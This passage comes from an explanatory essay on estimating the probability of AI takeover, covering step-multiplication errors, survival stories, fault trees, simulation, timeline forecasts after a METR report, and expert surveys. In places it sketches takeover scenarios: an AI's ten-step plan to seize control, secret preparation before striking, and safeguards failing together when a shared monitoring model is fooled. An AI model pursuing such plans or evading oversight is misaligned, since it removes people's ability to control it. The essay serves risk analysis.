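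Some steps may have little to do with one another. Carlsmith thought the difficulty of aligning AI was probably unrelated to how well governments would respond to an accident. A forecaster who put every step at 95% because the first one had happened would be overestimating how closely the steps are related. Steps can also be negatively related, for instance if a trillion-dollar accident frightened governments into banning the systems responsible. Carlsmith considered such a backlash quite likely after a large enough disaster, whereas Soares expected people to waste the warning, as he thought they had done with COVID-19.

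An informal poll shows how easily people's answers about the separate steps of a plan can be inconsistent with their answer about the whole plan. In 2023, Mowshowitz asked his Twitter followers about a superintelligence that was loose on the internet and wanted to kill everyone. To keep the question simple, he ruled out self-improvement and any fundamentally new technology. The AI had to follow an ordinary ten-step plan that began with making money and hiring people, and later included stopping rival superintelligences, taking control and automating the infrastructure it needed. Respondents judged each step assuming the earlier ones had worked, and then judged the plan as a whole.

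Overall, 34.1% of respondents thought the AI was favoured to succeed and 49.1% thought it was not. Multiplying the ten separate answers together gives the AI a far lower chance of success. Opinion on the whole plan was similar to opinion on its most doubted step, stopping rival superintelligences, which 43.7% expected to work and 48.6% did not.

Mowshowitz concluded that the answers must be highly correlated, with roughly the same 30% of people doubting each of the last five steps. For example, if 70% of voters support each of ten steps, multiplying the ten percentages gives less than 3%. But if the same 30% object every time, 70% support all ten steps. About a third of voters doubted that the AI could finish killing everyone once it controlled the world and no longer needed people, which suggests that some of them had never accepted the earlier assumptions.

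The poll is a good reason not to ask people about ten steps and multiply their answers, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of *s*. It was informal, Mowshowitz's followers aren't typical of the public, and a share of voters isn't a probability. Someone who gave each step a 51% chance could vote "probably" ten times and still be right to reject the plan, because 0.51^10 is about 0.1%.

### Many routes to disaster and few to safety

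A forecaster can make the opposite error by listing routes to disaster. If any one route is enough, more routes mean a higher total, and small overestimates add up. The post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* makes this point with the simplest case, in which the forecaster adds the routes' probabilities. Suppose there are ten routes to takeover, each with a true probability of 1%, and the forecaster gives each 5% because 1% feels overconfident. The forecaster's total is 50%, when the true probability of takeover by these routes is at most 10%.

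Adding also assumes that no two routes could both happen. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is

1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

which gives 40% for ten routes at 5% and just under 10% for ten routes at 1%. The formula prevents totals above 100%, but does nothing about the overestimates. According to the post, people seldom write such a sum down. They are more likely to say that the case for a disaster is "disjunctive", meaning that there are many ways for it to happen, and leave the inflated total to the reader's imagination.

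Another way to inflate the risk is to make safety depend on a long list of successes. Soares gave an example in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is pretty easy, and researchers approach the problem seriously and competently. Giving these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% produces a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares did not endorse these numbers, but used them to show what the argument looks like from the other side. Carlsmith replied that the result depends mainly on whether survival requires all three conditions. There is surely some chance of surviving with less than 20 years to prepare, or with researchers who are less than fully competent.

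In the dialogue about generalisation, one character argues that two dozen things will change when AI becomes too powerful to correct, and that people cannot get them all right on the first try. The other answers that this is the multiple-stage fallacy used to argue for doom. If people have an independent 95% chance of handling each change, their chance of handling all 24 is 29%. For a 90% chance overall, they would need about a 99.6% chance on each, which sounds absurdly confident.

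Programs can draw pleasing pictures, although the same reasoning would have ruled this out because they have to get hands, birds, colours and composition right all at once. They can do it because one kind of training solved many of these problems together. The two sides disagree about whether training will solve the problems of a superintelligence together in the same way, and counting the problems cannot settle that disagreement.

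### Survival stories

Three philosophers propose starting from the ways humanity could survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), describe four:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
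- Oversight: people can reliably detect and switch off the systems that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare the stories to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up. To calculate the probability of destruction, they multiply the chance that the first story fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed, and so on. If each story has a 50% chance of succeeding once the previous ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5^4, or 6.25%.

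| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Mainly trusts alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Mainly trusts a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must still give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of working to get the risk down to 5%, because 20% × 25% = 5%.

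This approach requires optimists to say what they are relying on. According to *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a reply to the article, most debates start by assuming that humanity will survive and then ask how likely a catastrophe is. Cappelen and colleagues reverse this and ask for an explanation of survival. This helps expose hidden assumptions, but the choice of starting point is not evidence about which outcome is more likely.

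This approach does not avoid the multiple-stage problem either. The probability of destruction is still a product of several failure probabilities, so each extra survival story lowers it unless the forecaster gives that story no chance. A fifth story with an even chance would cut 6.25% to about 3%. Cappelen and colleagues discuss further possibilities, such as lasting conflict between hostile AI systems that keeps any of them from destroying us, but mostly treat them as special cases of the original four. The failures can also share a cause. If alignment fails because researchers cannot identify an AI's goals, oversight may well fail for the same reason.

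The event also differs from a takeover as defined here. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They exclude a world where AI systems hold political control but leave people much freedom in their personal lives. Their technical plateau must also rule out AI that terrorists could use to destroy humanity, which would not involve AI seizing power. Their figures therefore should not be used directly in a forecast of takeover, especially an instant one.

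The article makes two arithmetic errors. For a forecaster who gives each story between 5% and 25%, it puts the risk between 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%, since 0.75^4 is about 0.32. It also says that the strong optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's, when in fact the pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. Their chances of survival are 99.99% and about 34%, a ratio of 2.9. Neither error affects the main argument, but both show how easy it is to lose track of whether one is multiplying successes or failures.

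### Fault trees

Paths to takeover combine steps that must all happen with alternative routes, any one of which is enough. Engineers represent these combinations with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the accident and works back to its causes. An AND gate means that every cause below it must occur, so their probabilities multiply, each conditional on the causes already counted. An OR gate means that any one of the causes below it is enough.

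Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum applied this method to the subject in *A model of pathways to artificial superintelligence catastrophe for risk and decision analysis* (2017). Their tree concerns a superintelligence that arises through recursive self-improvement, and it includes both features of the AI and the way people develop and manage it. It also shows where people could intervene to reduce the risk. To calculate a probability with the model, users have to find the numbers to put into it.

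A small tree shows how the gates work. Suppose a superintelligence exists and tries to seize control with probability 0.2. It succeeds if nobody notices in time (probability 0.5) or if people notice but fail to stop it (probability 0.4, given that they notice). The OR gate gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, and the AND gate above it gives 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. If there is also an independent 5% chance that people gradually hand over control without any attempt, a route that a plain list of steps would leave out, the total is 1 − 0.86 × 0.95, or about 18%.

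Fault trees can still give badly wrong answers when one cause appears in several places. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a thousand attempts. But if all three rely on the same AI model to read the logs, and half of each safeguard's failures happen because that model has been fooled, they fail together about 5% of the time. That is fifty times as often, even though each safeguard is as reliable as before. Adding the shared cause to the tree as a separate event corrects the error.

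Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object to a simpler formula that multiplies general factors such as an AI's capability, autonomy and access, because different routes to disaster need different factors. For example, people can do severe harm with an AI that has very little autonomy, so multiplying by autonomy would wrongly put the risk of misuse near zero. The two authors give no overall probability, and instead ask for a separate argument for each transition, from the first failure to its spread, then to people failing to stop it, and finally to their failing to recover.

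Their paper also distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment but notes that they can overlap. Their probabilities therefore cannot simply be added. If disempowerment has a probability of 10%, extinction 4%, and both together 3%, the chance of at least one is 11%, not 14%. Blocking one route may likewise reduce the total risk by less than that route's probability, since a capable AI might take another.

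### Simulating uncertain inputs

A forecaster who is unsure about the inputs can replace each number with a range. A Monte Carlo simulation then randomly draws a value for each step from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. In 2022, Froolow, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, did this with Carlsmith's six premises. The median and mean of the results were quite different, as they would be in almost any model of this kind.

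To see why, suppose that each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 20% or 80%, independently of the others. There are only 64 combinations, so the calculation can be done by hand.

| Steps at 80% | Share of combinations | Resulting probability of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 1.6% | 26% |
| Five | 9.4% | 6.6% |
| Four | 23.4% | 1.6% |
| Three | 31.3% | 0.41% |
| Two or fewer | 34.4% | 0.10% or less |

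The median result is 0.41% and the mean is 1.6%, nearly four times as high. Although the uncertainty about each step is symmetrical, multiplying the steps spreads out the high results more than the low ones, and about a ninth of the combinations account for two-thirds of the mean.

The mean is the right summary of the chance that a takeover happens. Imagine 1,000 worlds, of which 900 have a 1% risk and 100 have a 50% risk. About 59 worlds, or 5.9%, will suffer a takeover, even though the median risk is 1%. The median is still worth reporting because it shows that most plausible inputs give a low risk and that the estimate depends on a minority of them.

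When the steps are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means. In the example, 0.5^6 is also 1.6%. A simulation with independent steps therefore cannot correct an estimate that ignores correlation, however many times it runs. If the six steps in the example were equally likely to be all at 80% or all at 20%, the mean would be 13%. Carlsmith also tried a rough simulation and noted that drawing values at random narrowed the range of results somewhat but missed some of the correlations.

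The problem is particularly serious when the inputs come from a survey. Suppose half the respondents give each of five steps a 95% probability and the other half give each step 40%. Multiplying each respondent's answers together and averaging the results gives 39%, as with worlds A and B. A simulation that draws each step from a randomly chosen respondent gives an average of 14%, most of it from combinations of answers that no respondent gave. Drawing one respondent at a time and using all of that person's answers avoids this.

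### A checklist for auditing a product of steps

1. Compare the last step with the event you want. Carlsmith's product is for an existential catastrophe by 2070, so a forecast of takeover should leave out the sixth premise, and a forecast of instant takeover needs a factor for speed.
2. At each step, imagine that you have just watched all the earlier ones happen. Write down what you would have learned from them before choosing the number.
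3. Look for a cause that affects several steps, such as fast takeoff or weak institutions. If there is one, multiply separately in the worlds with and without it, and average the results at the end.
4. Try to reach the outcome without each step. If you can, the step is optional and the estimate needs another route.
5. Merge the steps into two or three and estimate again. A large change in the answer means that the length of the list was affecting it.
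6. Argue the other side in the same form. If you listed what must go wrong, list what must go right, and explain any gap between the two answers.
7. Average *s* only over cases in which the AI would make an attempt, since its decision to try depends on its chances.
8. Before adding routes together, check whether two of them could happen in the same future.
9. Change each input to the lowest and highest values you could defend. Report the range along with the mean, and say which input moves the result most.
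10. Redo the arithmetic, checking at each line whether the number is a chance of success or of failure.

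## Turning the estimate into a forecast with dates

Nearly all the figures for *a* and *s* assume that a superintelligence already exists. A forecast such as "the chance of an AI takeover by the end of 2027" also needs an estimate of when the superintelligence will arrive, and has to allow time for the takeover before the deadline.

### The formula

Divide the time before the deadline into months. For each month, take the chance that the first superintelligence arrives then, and multiply it by *a*, by *s* and by the chance that the takeover lag fits into the time left. Adding up the months gives the forecast:

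P(takeover by month *T*) = Σ P(arrival in month *t*) × *a* × *s* × P(lag ≤ *T* − *t*)

The sum runs over every month *t* from 1 to *T*, and the lag factor covers only attempts that succeed.

The formula's result is too low because it omits several ways a takeover could happen. A system too weak to count as a superintelligence might manage one, especially if companies and governments had already given it a lot of control. If the first superintelligence failed or never tried, a later one might succeed. People might also hand over control gradually, without any AI attempting to take it. The formula also uses the same *a* and *s* for every month, but an estimator who expects defences to improve can give later months a lower *s*.

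### When the lag matters

Suppose there is a one-third chance that a superintelligence arrives within a year, with every month equally likely, and that *a* × *s* is 0.3. If a takeover is instant, the chance that it happens within the year is 1/3 × 0.3, or 10%. If it takes six months, only a superintelligence that arrives in the first half of the year has time to complete it by the end of the year, so the chance falls to 5%.

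The same delay matters less over a longer period. If arrival is equally likely in every month of a three-year period, a six-month delay rules out only arrivals in the last six months, which removes a sixth of the risk. The three-year column below uses an assumed 60% chance of arrival within that time.

| Takeover lag | Takeover within one year | Takeover within three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 18.0% |
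| One week | 9.8% | 17.9% |
| One month | 9.2% | 17.5% |
| Six months | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| One year | 0% | 12.0% |
| Two years | 0% | 6.0% |

Shortening the lag from a week to a second adds only 0.2 percentage points to the one-year forecast. The shorter lag might raise *s*, because people would have no time to respond, but it hardly affects the date. If one successful takeover in ten takes a week or less, as in the earlier illustration, the chance of an instant takeover within the year is about 1%.

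Arrival may be more likely late in the year than early, because AI keeps improving. If the monthly chance rises in a straight line from zero, only a quarter of the year's chance falls in the first six months, so a six-month lag cuts the 10% to 2.5%.

Using an average lag can also give the wrong answer. Suppose half of successful takeovers take a week and the other half take two years. The correct probability of a takeover within the year is 4.9%, because the week-long takeovers can still finish in time, but the average lag of about a year would seem to rule one out.

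The lag also has to match the value of *s*. In the earlier model of secret preparation, an AI that waited 240 days had a 72% chance of success, and one that struck after seven days had a 7% chance. If each were certain to try, the one-year forecast would be about 8% for the AI that waited 240 days and 2% for the one that waited seven. Using the 72% figure with no lag would give 24% instead of 8%.

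### METR's estimate of faster AI research

Many forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026, largely because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

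The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives a ratio of 1.4. METR suggests Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

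METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

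Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the two growth rates add. Suppose each contributes one unit of growth a year. To raise the total from two units to four without buying compute any faster, researchers must improve algorithms three times as fast.

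They also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, then

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

and tripling the speed with the same compute takes 3², or nine, times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made their work about twelve times faster. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's simplest extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

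### The AI Futures Project's new dates

The AI Futures Project revised its timelines five days after METR's report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones:

- A superhuman AI researcher is roughly AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters think this will probably arrive in 2027.
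- A top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work. The forecasters give this a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The second milestone is close to the lower end of what counts as superintelligence, so it is the better one to use in the formula.

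Lifland and colleagues estimated the date of the first milestone in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
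| Run the project's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence for them than it seems, because most of the methods depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of it. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates are too early.

These forecasts had also changed a lot in three months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will reach an easier milestone, being good enough that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's central 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

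Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. Either something unlikely happened, METR's estimate is too high, or the model was wrong. If the model was wrong about the past year, it may be wrong about the next one too, and discarding the runs that didn't match METR's estimate would not necessarily fix it. The best support for the new forecast is that the straight-line method, which is simpler, still gives a date in 2027.

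Others who take METR's report seriously are more cautious. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks humanity could realistically pass the point of no return that year but probably won't.

### Why sceptics expect later dates

An AI that excels at AI research might still be poor at other things. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines often expect the step from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence to be slow, for instance because companies would need to collect data in other fields. METR studied only AI research, so its report should not change their minds about that step. This objection is probably the most important one for a takeover forecast, because the formula starts with the arrival of a superintelligence.

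Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute that researchers use for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, it makes sense for the company to give them more compute to test their ideas. In a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, the speed of software progress is proportional to

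labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

A company would need about 7.4 times as much labour to triple the speed with labour alone, or about 4.2 times as much if it also doubled its experiment compute relative to the trend. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half after allowing for extra experiment compute.

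The staff polls are weak evidence too. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made researchers seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2. According to Tadepalli, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's researchers were comparing the newest models with an older one, not with having no AI.

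These criticisms affect what happens after 2027 more than the date of the superhuman researcher. The straight-line method assumes no further acceleration, so it gives the same date whatever caused the recent progress, as long as that progress continues. But the acceleration is less likely to reinforce itself if extra compute caused much of it, because a company has to pay for that compute and cannot keep doubling its share of the world's chips.

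The measurements may also overstate what AI can do in real work. Forecasters often measure an AI's ability by the longest task it can complete at a given success rate, with length measured in human working time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated tasks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

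A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If task length doubled every four months, a constant gap of that size would delay a milestone by about 20 months, for example from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer. Sceptics who accept the rest of the November forecast could therefore add a year or two to its dates.

Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR likewise thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

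### Christiano's probabilities for the next year

In the interview that Patel published on 16 November 2026, Christiano said the chance of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions that would slow them down. He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen. He cited evidence including METR's report and hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

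Christiano's 10% allows for the possibility that developers take precautions, while his one-third assumes they do not slow down. Dividing 10% by one-third to get 30% therefore does not give his probability that a superintelligence would take over. The invented figures below are consistent with everything he said, if developers are as likely to proceed at full speed as to take precautions.

| | Full speed | With precautions | Overall |
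|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives within the year | 33% | 10% | 22% |
| Takeover within the year, if it arrives | 50% | 33% | 46% |
| Takeover within the year | 17% | 3% | 10% |

None of the figures in the middle row is 30%. Other figures would fit Christiano's words equally well, partly because "more like 10% than 1%" is imprecise. Measured by difference, anything above 5.5% is closer to 10% than to 1%, and measured by ratio, anything above about 3.2% is.

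Even if both estimates had made the same assumption about precautions, their ratio would not equal *a* × *s*, because the takeover also has to finish within the year. If every month were equally likely and the lag were six months, a ratio of 30% would mean that *a* × *s* was 60%. Some of Christiano's 10% might also come from systems that fall short of superintelligence.

A higher three-year figure needs more checking. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) attributes it to the Hinton Lectures but does not quote Christiano giving it. It also dates the lectures to 9–13 November, whereas the organiser's page, AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, gives 9–11 November. The remarks Field quotes from the lectures mention "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", but no percentage.

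Wells reported the "coin flip", and Mowshowitz paraphrases Christiano as giving a 50% chance of disaster, with no time limit, if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Christiano probably did give a figure near 50%, but these accounts could all come from one remark, so the recordings are worth checking before anyone relies on the figure. It would also apply only if nobody slows down, so it is not directly comparable with the 10%.

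### Why a yearly rate fits badly

A 10% risk of takeover each year for three years gives a total risk of about 27%, not 30%, because a takeover can happen in the second year only if it did not happen in the first. The chance of no takeover in three years is 0.9³, or 72.9%. Conversely, a 50% risk over three years corresponds to about 20.6% a year, since 1 − 0.5^(1/3) is about 0.206.

These conversions assume the risk is the same every year. That is reasonable for a hazard like flooding on a river that changes little, but the risk of takeover depends on a new technology. The risk should be low before a superintelligence exists, higher for some time afterward, and perhaps low again if people have learned to control it.

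For example, suppose the first superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving in the first year, a 20% chance in the second, a 10% chance in the third, and no chance of arriving later. Suppose also that it is equally likely to arrive in any month of a given year, that *a* × *s* is 0.3, and that the lag is six months.

| Year | Superintelligence arrives | Takeover in that year | Takeover so far |
|---|---|---|---|
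| 1 | 30% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 10% | 4.5% | 16.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 5 to 10 | 0% | 0% | 18.0% |

Assuming a constant 4.5% a year would give a forecast of 13% after three years, which is too low, and 37% after ten, more than twice the correct figure. The total can never exceed the chance that a superintelligence ever arrives multiplied by *a* × *s*, here 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%.

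A year without a takeover is also some evidence that the risk is lower. Suppose there is an even chance that we live in a world with a 20% risk every year, and otherwise there is no risk. The risk in the first year is then 10%. If nothing happens, the dangerous world becomes less likely, and the risk in the second year falls to 8.9%. But if developers also build a system much closer to superintelligence that year, the forecaster should probably raise the estimate instead.

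### Revising the forecast when timelines move

Christiano's timelines have shortened greatly in three years. In a 2023 interview with Patel, he gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040 of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that collects its energy. Spread evenly over the years to 2030, 15% is 2% or 3% a year. In 2026, he gave a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year. The comparison is rough because the milestones differ and the newer figure assumes no slowdown.

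His overall view of the danger may have changed much less. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of an April 2023 post, he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, without specifying a date. A 10% risk within one year is compatible with a 22% risk overall if he now expects much of the danger to come sooner. Shorter timelines can therefore change a one-year probability much more than an undated one.

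Suppose a forecaster first expects superintelligence within the next ten years, with every year equally likely, and then shortens the window to five years. With *a* × *s* at 0.3 and no lag, the risk in the first year doubles from 3% to 6%, but the risk over ten years stays at 30%. The ten-year figure should change only if the earlier arrival also affects *a* or *s*.

It might raise or lower them. Less time to prepare should raise both, but the AI would also arrive in a world with fewer robots and less automated industry, which should lower *s* for a quick takeover.

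Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, recommends updating separately on how soon AI will automate AI research and on whether progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Davidson considers METR's report strong evidence that automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. Extra labour roughly doubled the pace without hitting a compute shortage, which counts against the view that such a shortage would prevent any large speed-up, though one could still become a problem later.

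The formula can be updated with a new timeline, such as the AI Futures Project's November figures. If superintelligence has a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, and *a* × *s* is 0.3, the chance of takeover by then is 10.5% to 19.5% with no lag. Those figures are conditional on no deliberate slowdown. If there is a 40% chance of a slowdown that delays superintelligence beyond 2027, the range falls to about 6% to 12%.

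A lag between the arrival of superintelligence and a takeover would reduce the risk much further. Lifland and colleagues expect the superhuman researcher at some point in 2027, and superintelligence after that. If superintelligence could arrive only in the second half of 2027, a six-month lag would reduce the risk of takeover before 2028 to zero. The same attempts would succeed in 2028 instead, so moving the deadline to the end of 2028 would restore the whole risk.

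A forecaster who is unsure whether METR's estimate is correct can average the forecasts for both cases, weighted by how likely each case seems. Suppose superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving within a year if the estimate is correct and a 10% chance if it is not. Someone who is 60% confident in METR should then put the chance of arrival at 28%, and someone who finds Tadepalli more persuasive and is only 30% confident in METR should put it at 19%. With *a* × *s* at 0.3 and no lag, their takeover forecasts are 8.4% and 5.7%, a difference of less than 3 percentage points despite their strong disagreement about METR's report.

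How much a forecaster should revise also depends on what the old estimate already included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Yet six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. A forecaster who had taken that estimate seriously should have revised less in November than one who had ignored it. Anyone who expects the next report to shorten their timelines again should shorten them now, and be ready to lengthen them if the report shows less progress than expected.

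## Comparing the result with surveys and published forecasts

A forecaster can compare their probability of takeover with other people's, but most published figures concern some other event, cover a different period or assume something about how AI develops. The forecaster has to account for these differences before they can tell whether a gap between two numbers is a real disagreement.

### Surveys since 1972

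In about 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

Müller and Bostrom (2016) recount this poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and report their own, which 170 of 549 invited people answered in 2012 and 2013. Respondents were told to assume an AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They gave a median probability of 10% that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and 75% within thirty years. The 10% is the probability of a fast takeoff, not of a sudden takeover. On a separate question about the long-run effect on humanity, respondents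 gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 18%.

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. One group estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Another group estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause such an outcome. Their median was 10%, even though this narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one. According to Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* reports that the median doubled from 5% to 10% in the 2024 survey, but a change of wording had already produced a difference that large in 2023.

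The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament on existential risk in 2022. In it, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, tried to persuade one another. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the probability of extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

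More discussion did not close the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project for which the institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest results come from its expert panel, which answered in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as more than 10% of the world's people dying within five years. In its "rapid progress" scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. In September, the institute put a similar question to four leading AI models, and *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the median of their answers.

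| Probability of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

A forecaster who expects superintelligence soon should compare their estimate with the third row, because the second gives a lot of weight to futures in which advanced AI arrives late. The panel behind the second row had a median date of 2050 for AGI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. None of the rows includes a takeover in which few people die.

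Surveys that mention loss of control are rarer. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) questioned 111 national security professionals about it, among other subjects. They all answered before this year's incidents in which developers lost control of AI agents, as IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* points out, so the survey is most useful as a baseline for the next survey. In an October 2025 YouGov poll, 63% of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). That figure is the share of people who gave this answer, not the probability they had in mind, which could have been 55% or 95% for all of them.

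### Individual forecasts

People often give a "p(doom)", their probability of an AI disaster, without saying what doom includes. Christiano's April 2023 breakdown is unusually clear about this. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, and thought most people would die in about half of those cases. He added 9% for most people dying in other ways connected with AI, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for humanity ruining its future by some other route during a period of rapid change. An interviewer could have accurately reported his p(doom) as 11% (most people die because of a takeover), 20% (most people die), 22% (takeover) or 46% (any of these).

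Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports.

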